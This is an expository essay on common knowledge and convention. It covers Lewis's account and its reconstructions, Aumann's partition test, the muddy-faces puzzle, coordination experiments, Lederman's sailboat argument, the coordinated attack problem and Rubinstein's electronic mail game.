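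In *A Logical Framework for Convention* (2005), Giacomo Sillari instead used possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. On his account, Ann has reason to believe *x* if *x* is true in every world that is possible as far as she can tell. He also gave each person a set of claims she is aware of, and Ann actually believes *x* if she has reason to believe it and it is in her set. This separates the endless reasons from the few beliefs, but it doesn't explain why a person is aware of some levels and not others.

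Vromen found a more serious fault in Sillari's treatment of indication. In Sillari's model, the agreement indicates M to Ann if she has reason to believe it took place and, in fact, either it did not take place or M is true. Suppose Ann and Ben made the agreement and will both return, but Ann can't rule out a world in which Ben forgets. Then the agreement indicates M to her, and she has reason to believe it took place, but she has no reason to believe M. This contradicts detachment, which Sillari also assumed. Vromen saw no obvious way to remove the contradiction.

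Vromen's own reconstruction treats reasons as combinable. Let *r* be what Ann saw and heard in the market, which is a reason to believe that the agreement took place. Let *s* be her experience of people keeping such agreements, which is a reason to believe that if it took place, they will both return. Together they form a composite reason, *s*·*r*, to believe M. On this account, "The agreement indicates M to Ann" means that she has a reason to believe that the agreement implies M. This explains Lewis's "thereby", since *r* is part of her reason for believing M.

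To reach the second level, Vromen keeps the axiom about what A indicates to others. This gives Ann a reason to believe that Ben has a reason to believe that the agreement implies M. She therefore has a reason to believe that if Ben has a reason to believe the agreement took place, he has a reason to believe M. By clause 2, she also has a reason to believe that the agreement implies that Ben has a reason to believe it took place. Linking these two implications and applying detachment gives her a reason to believe that Ben has a reason to believe M. Vromen can prove the axiom about reasoning on another's behalf instead of assuming it, and he doesn't need people to have reasons for every logical truth. The composite reasons get more complicated at each level, which might explain why higher-order beliefs are so demanding.

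Vromen's reading seems the closest of the three reconstructions to what Lewis wrote, but it allows Ann to have a reason to believe that Ben will return and a better reason to believe that he won't, perhaps because he has missed their last five appointments. Having a reason at every level may then not be enough for her to go back to the market.

Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, tries to assume as little as possible about shared standards. He represents a person's inductive standards by how many times she is willing to change her mind about a question. In one example, Alice has agreed to keep enough collateral in an account, and Bob checks it regularly. No method is guaranteed to tell Bob whether the account will eventually stay above the required level, because it could always dip again. But he can test the stronger claim that it will dip at most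 twice and then stay above. He starts by accepting this claim, changes his mind at each dip and each recovery, and rejects it for good at a third dip. That takes at most five changes of mind, so if Bob will tolerate five, he has what Namachivayam calls inductive reason to believe the claim. If the claim is true, he also has a true reason to believe that the account will eventually stay above the required level.

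People with different tolerances can have common knowledge on this account, but this requires an endless list of conditions instead of Lewis's three. A must indicate to everyone that *x* is true and that everyone has inductive reason to believe A. It must also indicate to everyone that it indicates these things to everyone, and so on. However, Namachivayam gives a finite rule for showing that all the conditions hold.

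He also argues that Lewis asked for too much by requiring one basis for every level, since people could have a different true reason for each level. Lewis himself described a case where people have different evidence. An American driver who has always seen people keep right can expect an oncoming driver to have had similar experience, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars.

### How common knowledge enters the definition of convention

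Suppose Ann and Ben need to meet every week. At first they make a new agreement each time. After a few weeks one of them says "see you here next week", and eventually they both turn up without arranging it. Lewis called this kind of regularity a convention. On his first, rough definition, a regularity in how people behave in a recurring coordination problem is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do.

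By then Ann and Ben base their expectations on their past meetings rather than on a single conversation. Each new meeting gives them more reason to expect the next, so the convention sustains itself. It needn't have begun with an agreement. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents developed a convention that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited, though the opposite rule would have worked almost as well.

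Lewis then strengthened the definition by requiring common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why. Suppose Ann goes to the market every week because she thinks Ben goes there out of mindless habit, and Ben goes because he thinks the same about her. They meet the first definition, but each is wrong about why the other comes, and Lewis did not want to call this a convention. Correcting that one mistake isn't enough, because Ann might realise that Ben comes to meet her but think that he believes she comes out of habit, and the same error can reappear at any higher level. If their preferences and expectations are common knowledge, they have reason to avoid the error at every level.

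### Whether conventions need common knowledge

Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, argued that almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society, and that the definition of convention is better without this requirement. But he relied on the formal theory of knowledge that Aumann and others developed, and Lewis's version is less demanding. A driver may have good reason to believe things about strangers that she doesn't strictly know.

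A driver also doesn't need a general belief about the whole population. Sillari (2008), in *Common Knowledge and Convention*, highlights Lewis's distinction between knowing a convention in each particular case and knowing it as a general rule. It is enough for her to have reason to expect that this oncoming driver will keep right, that he expects the same of her, and so on. Binmore's point still has some force, because any large population includes newcomers and people who have misunderstood, so Lewis's clauses will hold at best for nearly everyone.

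Evolutionary models give a different reason to doubt that convention requires common knowledge. In these models, working out what others will do takes effort, so people adapt to what those around them have been doing and occasionally try something else at random. A population can settle on driving on one side of the road without anyone thinking about anyone else's expectations. Sillari accepted that common knowledge is unnecessary in certain classes of games. He concluded that an accurate description of human conventions may include it, but that a rational reconstruction of convention doesn't require it. The stag hunt supports his conclusion, since Ann's belief threshold is the same wherever her confidence comes from.

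Campigotto replies that evolutionary models are a useful complement to Lewis's theory but can't replace it, because they leave out most of the reasoning. This omission matters when a convention has to change, as when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Drivers who only copied what had worked the day before would have kept left on the first morning. To change sides together, drivers had to expect each other to respond to the new rule.

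Campigotto is mainly concerned with conventions that rest on false beliefs. A man and a woman who met by chance in a bar return every week without agreeing to. She thinks they are both there as friends, while he is in love with her and hopes she will change her mind. Similarly, members of a violent gang may be privately uneasy about what they do, though each believes the others approve. In both cases, people's false beliefs about each other lead them to behave in ways that never prove those beliefs wrong.

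His longest example is the relationship between Britain and its American colonies from the 1690s to the 1760s. He models it as a game with two equilibria, in which each side most wanted joint cooperation but would rather break with the other than cooperate alone. Britain cooperated by staying out of the colonies' domestic affairs, and the colonists cooperated by not revolting. The colonists thought that long practice had given them a right to govern themselves. The British thought that Parliament was supreme and that self-government was a privilege they allowed because it was useful, especially while France was a threat. Neither side realised that the other disagreed, but both concluded that the existing arrangement should continue.

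Campigotto shows that Lewis's derivation still works in such cases if each person reasons from a private view of the situation and a possibly mistaken guess about the other's view. Britain and the colonies therefore had reason, at every level, to believe that the arrangement should continue, though each misunderstood why the other accepted it. Lewis could deny that this was a true convention, since he wanted people's reasons for conforming to be common knowledge too, but the arrangement guided behaviour for decades much as a convention would.

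False beliefs may leave a convention more fragile, however. After defeating France in the Seven Years' War, Britain introduced fairly small taxes in the colonies to help pay for the war, through the Sugar Act of 1764 and the Stamp Act of 1765. The colonists thought the taxes were unlawful, and the British mistook their anger for disloyalty. If each side had understood the other's view, Britain might have foreseen that even a small tax would threaten the whole arrangement.

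## How public events create common knowledge

Ann and Ben's agreement in the market was public because each could see the other taking part. Lewis explained how such an event can support every level of expectation. Aumann's definition, which starts from the states of the world that each person can't rule out, lets us work out exactly what a public event changes.

### States and partitions

The standard illustration is a puzzle that J. E. Littlewood published in 1953, though he noted that it was already well known. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, some friends have eaten barbecued ribs at a picnic, and some have sauce on their faces. Each can see the others' faces but not her own. Suppose there are three diners, and Cathy and Jennifer are messy while Mark is clean.

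Each of the three diners' faces is either clean or messy, so there are eight possible states. In state 0, everyone is clean. The other states are named by the initials of the messy diners: C, J, M, CJ, CM, JM and CJM. The actual state is CJ. Cathy sees that Jennifer is messy and Mark is clean, so she can't tell whether the state is J or CJ. The eight states form four such pairs, and she can't tell the two states in a pair apart. These pairs are the cells of her information partition.

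| Diner | Cells of the diner's partition |
|---|---|
| Cathy | {0, C}, {J, CJ}, {M, CM}, {JM, CJM} |
| Jennifer | {0, J}, {C, CJ}, {M, JM}, {CM, CJM} |
| Mark | {0, M}, {C, CM}, {J, JM}, {CJ, CJM} |

An event is a set of states. For example, "at least one diner is messy" is the set of all states except 0. A person knows an event if it contains every state she can't rule out. In symbols, if H(*s*) is the cell of her partition that contains state *s*, she knows event E at *s* when H(*s*) ⊆ E.

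Let K(E) be the set of states in which everyone knows E. This is an event too, so we can ask where everyone knows it, which gives K(K(E)), and so on. E is common knowledge in a state that belongs to every set in this sequence. For "at least one diner is messy", the sequence soon runs out:

| Event | States in which it is true |
|---|---|
| At least one diner is messy | C, J, M, CJ, CM, JM, CJM |
| Everyone knows this | CJ, CM, JM, CJM |
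| Everyone knows that everyone knows this | CJM |
| Everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows this | No state at all |

In the actual state, CJ, all three diners know that someone is messy. But Cathy doesn't know that Jennifer knows. As far as Cathy can tell, her own face might be clean, in which case Jennifer would see two clean faces.

### Aumann's test

Aumann found a way to test for common knowledge without going through the levels. The test starts with the actual state and adds every state that somebody can't tell apart from it. The same step is then repeated for each state added, until no new ones turn up. An event is common knowledge if and only if it is true in all the states collected.

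In state CJ, Cathy can't rule out J, and in J, Jennifer couldn't rule out 0, where nobody is messy. It therefore isn't common knowledge that someone is messy. Chains like this connect all eight states, so before anyone speaks, nothing about who is messy is common knowledge.

The test works because each link in a chain corresponds to one level. The two links from CJ to 0 mean that Cathy can't rule out that Jennifer can't rule out that everyone is clean, so the second level fails. If no chain leads to a state where the event is false, every level holds.

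The collections of connected states also form a partition. It is the finest partition that is coarser than everyone's, meaning it merges people's cells only as much as needed for each person's cells to fit inside the merged ones. For the diners, it has a single cell containing all eight states.

Economists call an event public if everyone knows it whenever it happens. Aumann's test implies that a fact is common knowledge exactly when it follows from a public event that has occurred. Such an event plays much the same role as Lewis's basis for common knowledge, but Aumann's model is stricter because it assumes that whatever people know is true, that they know all its logical consequences, and that everyone knows everyone else's partition of the states.

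Aumann used the test to prove that two people who start with the same probabilities can't "agree to disagree". Suppose Ann and Ben have seen different evidence about tomorrow's weather, and it is common knowledge what probability each now gives to rain. Ann's figure is 70%. The merged cell that contains the actual state consists of whole cells of Ann's partition. She gives rain 70% in every one of them, so the probability of rain across the merged cell must also be 70%. The merged cell also consists of whole cells of Ben's partition, so by the same reasoning that probability must equal his figure, which is therefore 70% too. The two figures can differ if Ann and Ben know each other's figures but don't have common knowledge of them.

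### What the cook's announcement changes

The cook now comes out, sees the diners' faces, and tells them all that at least one of them is messy. He says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. All three diners already knew that someone was messy, yet Cathy and Jennifer both reach for a napkin at the second ring.

| What everyone hears or sees | States this rules out | States that remain |
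|---|---|---|
| The cook says that someone is messy | 0 | C, J, M, CJ, CM, JM, CJM |
| Nobody moves at the first ring | C, J, M | CJ, CM, JM, CJM |
| Cathy and Jennifer wipe their faces at the second ring | CM, JM, CJM | CJ |

Once the cook has ruled out state 0, a diner who was the only messy one would see two clean faces, know that she was messy, and wipe her face at the first ring. When nobody does, everyone can rule out C, J and M. Cathy couldn't tell whether the state was J or CJ. J is now ruled out, so she knows she is messy. Jennifer reasons in the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Mark can't tell whether the state is CJ or CJM until he sees them do this. If he had been messy too, they would not have wiped their faces until the third ring.

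If the cook had rung the bell without saying anything, nobody would ever have moved. A lone messy diner could not have known she was messy, so the others would have learned nothing from her sitting still at the first ring. Whispering the news to each diner separately would have been just as useless if none of them knew about the other whispers.

So Cathy did learn something new from the announcement, but about Jennifer's knowledge rather than anyone's face. If all three had been messy, each would already have known that the others knew someone was messy, and the announcement would have added something only at the third level. If n diners are messy, they all wipe their faces at the nth ring.

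This conclusion depends on how well the diners reason. With two messy diners, Cathy only needs to trust Jennifer to make one easy inference. With ten, each would have to trust the others to follow a long argument about what the rest would have done by the ninth ring. Few of Kneeland's subjects could have justified even the fourth step of such an argument, so ten real diners would probably take a long time to get their ice cream.

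### Experiments with messengers and loudspeakers

The puzzle shows what perfect reasoners would do after a public announcement. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether ordinary people respond to publicity too. In their task, a kind of stag hunt, participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a higher one, which they earned only if the partner tried too. The researchers ran four experiments with 1,033 people and varied the costs and payoffs, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

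*Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a version in which participants played a baker who could make hot dog buns. Their partner, a butcher, would make hot dogs only if the going price was high enough. Four groups of bakers learned the price in different ways.

| Knowledge | What the baker knew | Share who tried to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
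| Private | The price, but not whether the butcher knew it | About 10% |
| Second-level | The butcher knew the price, but not that the baker did | Just under half |
| Third-level | The butcher knew the price and knew that the baker did, but not that the baker knew this about him | Just under half |
| Common | A loudspeaker had announced the price to everyone | More than in any other group |

These results don't fit the idea that people carefully reason through the levels one by one. A butcher facing a baker with second-level knowledge is in the same position as someone with private knowledge, and only about 10% of people with private knowledge tried to coordinate. If butchers behaved as bakers did, the baker's attempt would succeed about one time in ten, yet almost half the bakers tried. With third-level knowledge, the chance of success would rise to almost one in two, but bakers were about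 as willing to try as before. Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category, and the lack of a clear difference between the second and third levels supports that conclusion.

Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, though. A message about who has told whom what is harder to understand than a loudspeaker announcement. Lederman's *Common Knowledge* discusses an example in which students win $10 each if they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. If their professor tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, they will probably all write "Maine". If she whispers it to each of them, adding that she has told everyone but that nobody else knows she has, they probably won't. Lederman points out that as the whispers get more complicated, students may fail to follow them, or doubt that the others have. They may then lack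 even the few levels of knowledge that the whisper was supposed to give them, so the example doesn't prove that they needed infinitely many.

Later experiments found that publicity also matters in larger groups. Deutchman and colleagues (2022), in *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game*, used a game in which a group gets a shared benefit only if its members contribute enough. In two studies with 4,111 participants, people were more likely to contribute when the required amount was common knowledge than when they knew it privately. Deutchman and colleagues propose that common knowledge makes people less uncertain about whether others will cooperate. If so, common knowledge helps by moving people past their belief thresholds, and anything else that gave them the same confidence should work as well. Külpmann and Khantadze (2016), in *Identifying the reasons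 for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*, found that when people lacked common knowledge, they failed to coordinate because of differences in how they think, which the study modelled as "cognitive types".

### Do people infer all the levels from a public event?

A public event might also make people coordinate without thinking about each other's minds. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without any beliefs about other corals. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, acknowledge that the earlier experiments can't rule out that people coordinate this way too, so they asked people directly what someone who had witnessed an event could believe about another witness.

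In the first study, 60 people read short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes in front of the garden they share. In the public version, they are watering the garden together when it happens. In another version, only Edward is there, and Sally's roommate phones to tell her that a car crashed and that Edward saw it. Participants then rated how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs, from "a car crash just happened" to a statement with six layers of knowledge about knowledge.

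After the public version, the average rating was 87.7 out of 100 for the crash itself, 76.2 for two layers, 74.1 for four and 72.5 for six, so people's confidence barely fell after the second layer. The participants also saw a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could hold in mind, and chose which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought Edward and Sally would both know the fact however many layers there were, the second thought they wouldn't, and the third had no idea. After a public event, 63.3% sided with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew what the other knew.

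The difference was larger in the second study, in which 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see someone spill coffee in a library. When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5% of participants accepted the 18-layer belief, compared with 17.5% when both guards saw the spill but neither could see the other.

These questions come close to Lewis's notion of reason to believe, since people judged whether a belief was justified without having to hold it themselves. The results suggest that people see a public event as supporting layer after layer of belief, as his account predicts. But some people wrongly accepted the 18-layer belief when the guards couldn't see each other. Two of the three researchers made the same kind of mistake while designing the second study, when they credited a character with one layer too many, and the third caught it. Neither study tested whether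 people rely on these inferences when they decide what to do.

### Rituals, advertisements and blunt remarks

According to *Beyond unison*, a paper about making music together, Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) argues that public rituals are devices for generating common knowledge, which people need when they have to settle on one of several equilibria. A circle works well for this because everyone in it can see everyone else and can see that the others can too. But *Beyond unison* argues that making music together requires less than common knowledge. In its account, it is enough that everyone could perceive what happened and that each person knows the others perceived it.

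Chwe made a similar argument about advertising. Viewers of a prominent advertisement for a new technology standard or online marketplace learn about the product, and also that many other people have heard of it. Chwe found that companies selling goods that people prefer to buy when others do too tended to advertise on more popular television programmes and to pay more per viewer. Companies may also choose popular programmes to reach people who watch little else, or because viewers may take an expensive slot as a sign of confidence in the product. But these reasons would apply to many kinds of goods, whereas the pattern Chwe found depends on the kind of good, which supports the argument. Even so, viewers may only need to expect that the product will be popular, which is a first-order expectation.

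The psychologist Steven Pinker, who also worked on the experiments with bakers and security guards, makes much broader claims in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025). He uses common knowledge to explain such things as political power, financial markets, laughter, tears, anonymous donations and long goodbyes. He also uses it to explain indirect speech. Pinker thinks common knowledge is what confirms or ends a social relationship, and a blunt statement creates it in a way that a polite euphemism doesn't. If someone only hints at an unwelcome proposal, both people can carry on as before, even if both understood the hint.

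It is harder to show that common knowledge made the difference in a historical event. *The problem with common knowledge*, a review of the book, discusses Pinker's example of Joe Biden's disastrous debate in 2024. Polls suggest that many people already believed Biden was mentally unfit and that their number didn't increase much afterwards, but after the debate everyone knew that everyone else had seen him struggle. He withdrew four weeks later. This fits Pinker's theory, but the debate may also have changed the minds of a few people whose views mattered far more than the average voter's, such as donors and party leaders. The polls can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

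In *From Game Theory to Gossip*, his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Pinker calls common knowledge necessary for coordination. That is too strong, and he seems to accept a weaker claim in interviews. He told Yascha Mounk that a focal point very often solves a coordination problem when there is no literal common knowledge. He told Social Science Space that people can't keep many nested thoughts in mind, and that in practice common knowledge comes from a conspicuous event. For example, a rumour that a bank is in trouble can start a run on it, because no bank holds enough cash to repay all its customers at once. A customer who thinks that enough others will withdraw their money has a good reason to withdraw hers, even if she hasn't considered what they think about her.

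### Lederman's sailboat

These arguments all assume that a conspicuous event can produce common knowledge. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that such events may never produce it in the strict sense, which requires actual knowledge at every level. His argument applies even to perfect reasoners looking at something in plain view.

Roman and Columba are game show contestants, each with a button. They can see each other's faces and the stage. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another boat chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both contestants press, each wins $1,000. Otherwise, anyone who pressed pays $100. Today's new mast is 300 cm tall, so anyone can see that it is taller.

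But people don't see heights exactly. Lederman supposes that when one object is 3% taller than another, people judge correctly which is taller 80% of the time. That isn't reliable enough for knowledge, just as someone can't know that a coin will land heads because it does so 80% of the time. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 3% shorter, or 291 cm, to Columba. If it did look 291 cm to her, for all she would know it looks about 282 cm to him. Each further step lowers the height by another 3%.

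After *k* steps the height is 300 × 0.97^*k* cm, which falls to about 97 cm at the 37th step. One more step goes from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is, so at the 38th level, Roman and Columba don't know that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Aumann's test involves finding a chain like this one, in which tiny uncertainties connect a 300 cm mast to one shorter than the toy's.

The argument requires Roman to be unsure only of how the mast looks to her, not of how it looks to him. It also requires both of them to know the 3% figure, to know that the other knows it, and so on, so in Lederman's story the hosts teach them the relevant facts about vision in advance. Lederman accepts that people rarely, if ever, share such information, so the argument doesn't prove that nobody has common knowledge. But he thinks it undermines the usual reason for supposing that we have it, which is that nothing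 in principle prevents us from reaching each further level of knowledge about something in plain view.

Lederman also extends the argument well beyond heights. He can get from a sailboat to a piece of canvas hanging on a pole by changing the width, shape and colour a little at each step. He can get from words to animal noises by changing a voice in the same way, so even the cook's announcement wouldn't be common knowledge. One could object that people just know some things, such as that the person beside them isn't a rock, even if they make small errors about shades and sizes. Lederman replies that some variation in how things appear will remain even when someone combines all her senses with everything she has learned, and he can build the chain from that variation.

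Roman should obviously press his button all the same. If he is sure that the mast is taller and gives Columba's pressing a probability *p*, pressing is worth an average of 1,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars to him. He breaks even when *p* is 1/11, so his belief threshold is only about 9%. Lederman thinks ordinary experience is enough for Roman to reach that threshold. People usually do their part when it is obvious that everyone would benefit, just as they usually avoid walking into each other on the street. Roman has seen this often enough to predict that Columba will press, without thinking about what she knows about him. Similarly, people can usually work an unfamiliar doorknob even if they can't explain how they know which way to turn it.

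### How Lewis's version survives

Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that the contestants, Roman and Columba, lack common knowledge in the strict sense, but argue that they have it in Lewis's sense, which requires only reasons to believe. Someone can have a good reason to believe a claim without ruling out that it is false. For example, Roman has a reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall even though, for all he knows, it is 291 cm.

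Roman and Columba both have a clear view of the stage and of each other, and this shared situation is the basis for their common knowledge. Bozdag and Roy assume that the situation meets Lewis's clauses and indicates to both that the mast is taller than 100 cm. By Lewis's derivation, each then has reason to believe this, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it, and so on at every level.

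Lederman's chain doesn't interfere, because each of its steps is conditional. Roman has reason to believe that if the mast were 291 cm tall, Columba might have reason to believe it was 282 cm. To conclude anything from this about what she actually has reason to believe, he would need reason to believe that the mast is 291 cm tall, but he merely can't rule it out.

Bozdag and Roy built a formal model to show that the two claims are consistent. Each contestant ranks the states that he or she can't rule out by how plausible they are. A contestant knows what is true in all of these states, but has reason to believe whatever is true in the most plausible ones. The states that Roman and Columba can't rule out form chains along which the mast's height falls below 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge in the strict sense. The most plausible state for both is the one in which the mast is 300 cm tall,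 so each has reason to believe that it is 300 cm tall, that the other has reason to believe this, and so on at every level.

Their point also makes sense without the model. Roman has no more reason to think the mast looks shorter to Columba than to think it looks taller. His best guess about her estimate is therefore his own estimate, and so is his best guess about her best guess about his. Lederman gets below 100 cm only by taking the lower end of the range at every step of his chain.

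Lederman anticipated part of this reply. He holds that his premises are at least as plausible if we replace "know" with "justifiedly believe", so his argument would seem to apply to Lewis's version after all. Whether it does depends on how much a justified belief has to rule out. If Roman can justifiedly believe that the mast looks taller than 291 cm to Columba, even though he might be wrong, the first step of the argument fails. Lewis's reasons to believe are fallible in this way, so Bozdag and Roy seem to be right about his version.

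However, they assume rather than show that the shared situation is a basis for common knowledge. They offer their model only for this case, not as a general theory of reasons, and leave open whether it would work when people communicate by messages that might not arrive.

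## What happens when messages can be lost

Ann and Ben made their agreement face to face, and the diners were at the same table when the cook spoke. People who are apart have to send messages, which may not arrive. Even if every message gets through, the possibility that one was lost is enough to prevent common knowledge.

### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the standard illustration in 1978. In Halpern and Moses's version, from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), two generals are camped on hilltops overlooking a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for each trip and might get lost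 or be captured. On this night, he gets through every time. The problem is to work out how long the generals will take to coordinate an attack.

Two generals who will each attack only if sure that the other will too can never coordinate an attack through messages that might be lost. Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, and B won't attack without the message, so A needs a confirmation. B sends one but doesn't know whether it arrived, and A won't attack without the confirmation, so B needs a confirmation of the confirmation. Each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same doubt, so no number of them is enough.

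Aumann's test shows that no number of confirmations makes A's plan common knowledge. Suppose *n* messages have arrived, where *n* can be as large as we like. The sender of the last one can't rule out that only *n* − 1 arrived. If only *n* − 1 had arrived, the sender of message *n* − 1 couldn't have ruled out that only *n* − 2 arrived. This chain continues down to the state in which nothing arrived, where B can't rule out that A never sent a message and has no plan.

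Halpern and Moses also give a direct proof that no procedure can guarantee a joint attack. If no messages arrive, nobody attacks. Suppose some procedure did work, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack even if it didn't arrive. So the generals would also attack after one fewer message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

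The two proofs are closely related. Halpern and Moses showed that whenever generals with a perfect procedure attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking, and that when messages can fail in this way, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. But they noted that real generals could probably manage with less than a guarantee, such as a procedure which ensures that if one general attacks, the other very probably will too.

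### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein added probabilities and payoffs to a story like this one. His electronic mail game shows that even a tiny chance of losing a message can prevent people from cooperating. We can adapt it to the stag hunt.

Suppose there is a deer in the forest with probability 1/2, and only Ann has a camera that shows whether it is there. If it is, her computer automatically emails Ben's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message is lost with probability *e*, and Ann and Ben can't influence the exchange. When it ends, each sees how many messages their own computer sent and then decides what to hunt.

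To make the arithmetic easier, we subtract 3 from every payoff in the original stag hunt. Hunting hare is then worth 0. Hunting stag is worth 1 if there is a deer and the other hunter comes too, and −3 otherwise. Each hunter's belief threshold is still 3/4.

If *e* is 0.1 and there is a deer, the computers send ten messages on average. The first few possibilities are:

| Sent by Ann's computer | Sent by Ben's computer | What happened | Probability |
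|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | There is no deer | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Ann's first message got lost | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | Ben's first message got lost | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1 | Ann's second message got lost | 0.0405 |
| 2 | 2 | Ben's second message got lost | 0.0365 |

Suppose Ann's screen shows that her computer has sent one message. It got no reply, so either her message got lost, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that it was her message is therefore

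*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*).

When a player's message goes unanswered, the probability that the message was lost, rather than the reply, is always more than 1/2, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. If *e*, the chance that any one message is lost, is 0.1, this probability is 10/19, or about 0.53. It is the same however many messages came before.

We start from the case where Ann's computer has sent nothing and work upward. The last column of the next table gives the highest payoff a player could expect from hunting stag, assuming the other player hunts stag unless earlier rows have ruled it out.

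| Player and messages sent | What the player thinks | Most that hunting stag could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, 0 | There is certainly no deer | −3 |
| Ben, 0 | There is a 10/11 chance that there is no deer | −2.64 |
| Ann, 1 | There is a 10/19 chance that Ben has sent 0 and will hunt hare | −1.11 |
| Ben, 1 | There is a 10/19 chance that Ann has sent only 1 and will hunt hare | −1.11 |
| Ann, 2 | There is a 10/19 chance that Ben has sent only 1 and will hunt hare | −1.11 |

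Every later row follows the same pattern as the last three. Whatever number a player sees, the other has more likely than not reached only the row above, where hunting hare is the best choice. So both always hunt hare, even after a thousand messages. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) work through the same argument in *Rubinstein’s Proof*, with a gain of 2 and a loss of 4.

Better equipment wouldn't help, because from the third row on, hunting stag is worth at most −(2 + *e*)/(2 − *e*), which approaches −1 as *e* approaches zero but never rises above it. If the deer were common knowledge, hunting stag together would be an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this a "sharp discontinuity", because knowledge of any finite order leads to a different prediction from common knowledge.

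Ann and Ben would both benefit from binding themselves to a rule about how many messages are enough, but if they only agree on one in advance, each has a reason to break it in the borderline case. Suppose they agree to hunt stag if their own computers have sent at least two messages. When there is a deer, they will both hunt it 73% of the time, and Ann will hunt it alone 8% of the time. On average this is worth about 0.49 to Ann and 0.73 to Ben, which is much better than hunting hare. But if Ann's screen shows exactly two messages, Ben has more likely than not sent only one, so she would rather wait for a third. If Ben expects this, he will also want to wait for a third, and then she will want to wait for a fourth.

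The payoffs matter too. If the hare were worth only 1 in the original stag hunt, the belief threshold would be 1/4. Ann could then hunt stag after sending one message, because the 9/19 chance that it had reached Ben would exceed the threshold.

### What people actually do

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, imagines the generals telling the queen that they didn't attack because they had exchanged only seventeen messages, which would be a ridiculous excuse. A general who has just received his fourth message could sensibly reason that the other has received three, that anyone would attack after three, and that he should therefore attack too. He may know that they lack common knowledge and not care. Rubinstein also found his own result hard to believe, and suspected that the problem was that people don't reason by mathematical induction.

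Experiments support this suspicion, at least for inexperienced players. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki 2014) discusses results that the economist Colin Camerer reported in 2003. Subjects played a version of the electronic mail game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds, very few chose the safe option, and none did after six or more messages. But as they gained experience, they waited for more and more messages, eventually more than the experiment allowed. This closely resembles the failure of Ann and Ben's agreement, with each player wanting to be slightly more cautious than the other.

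In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested 802 people in a game without messages. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both incur a penalty of up to 921 times the smallest deduction in the game.

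Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to worry that her colleague will arrive at 9:00 and go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to worry that her colleague will arrive at 8:50 and have that worry, and so on back to the earliest bus. The only rule that never fails is for both always to go to the office. But participants tried to meet in the canteen even when they had very little shared knowledge, and kept trying after large penalties. Bolander and colleagues think that people can't easily tell a few levels of shared knowledge from common knowledge.

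But the canteen was not always a foolish choice. Someone who arrives at 8:20 and expects most people arriving then to choose the canteen would probably be penalized for going to the office. However, people have to switch to the office at some arrival time, and whatever that time is, one colleague can arrive before it and the other after.

### Doubting that the other person is rational

The argument for always hunting hare requires common knowledge that the players are rational. From the third row of the table on, each row requires one more level of certainty about each other's rationality, as each further order of expectation did in the original stag hunt. Game theorists almost always assume common knowledge of rationality, but Lederman thinks they should give up that assumption here.

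Lederman proved a theorem about the generals that uses belief instead of knowledge. In it, a general is rational if he attacks only when he believes the other will, and transparent if, whenever he is attacking, he believes that he is. If both generals are rational and transparent, and commonly believe that they are, then they both attack only if they commonly believe that they are both attacking. If both attack, each believes that the other is attacking because he is rational, and that he himself is attacking because he is transparent. So each believes that both are attacking. Since each also believes that the other is rational and transparent, he can repeat this reasoning from the other's position and conclude that the other believes both are attacking, and so on for every higher level of belief.

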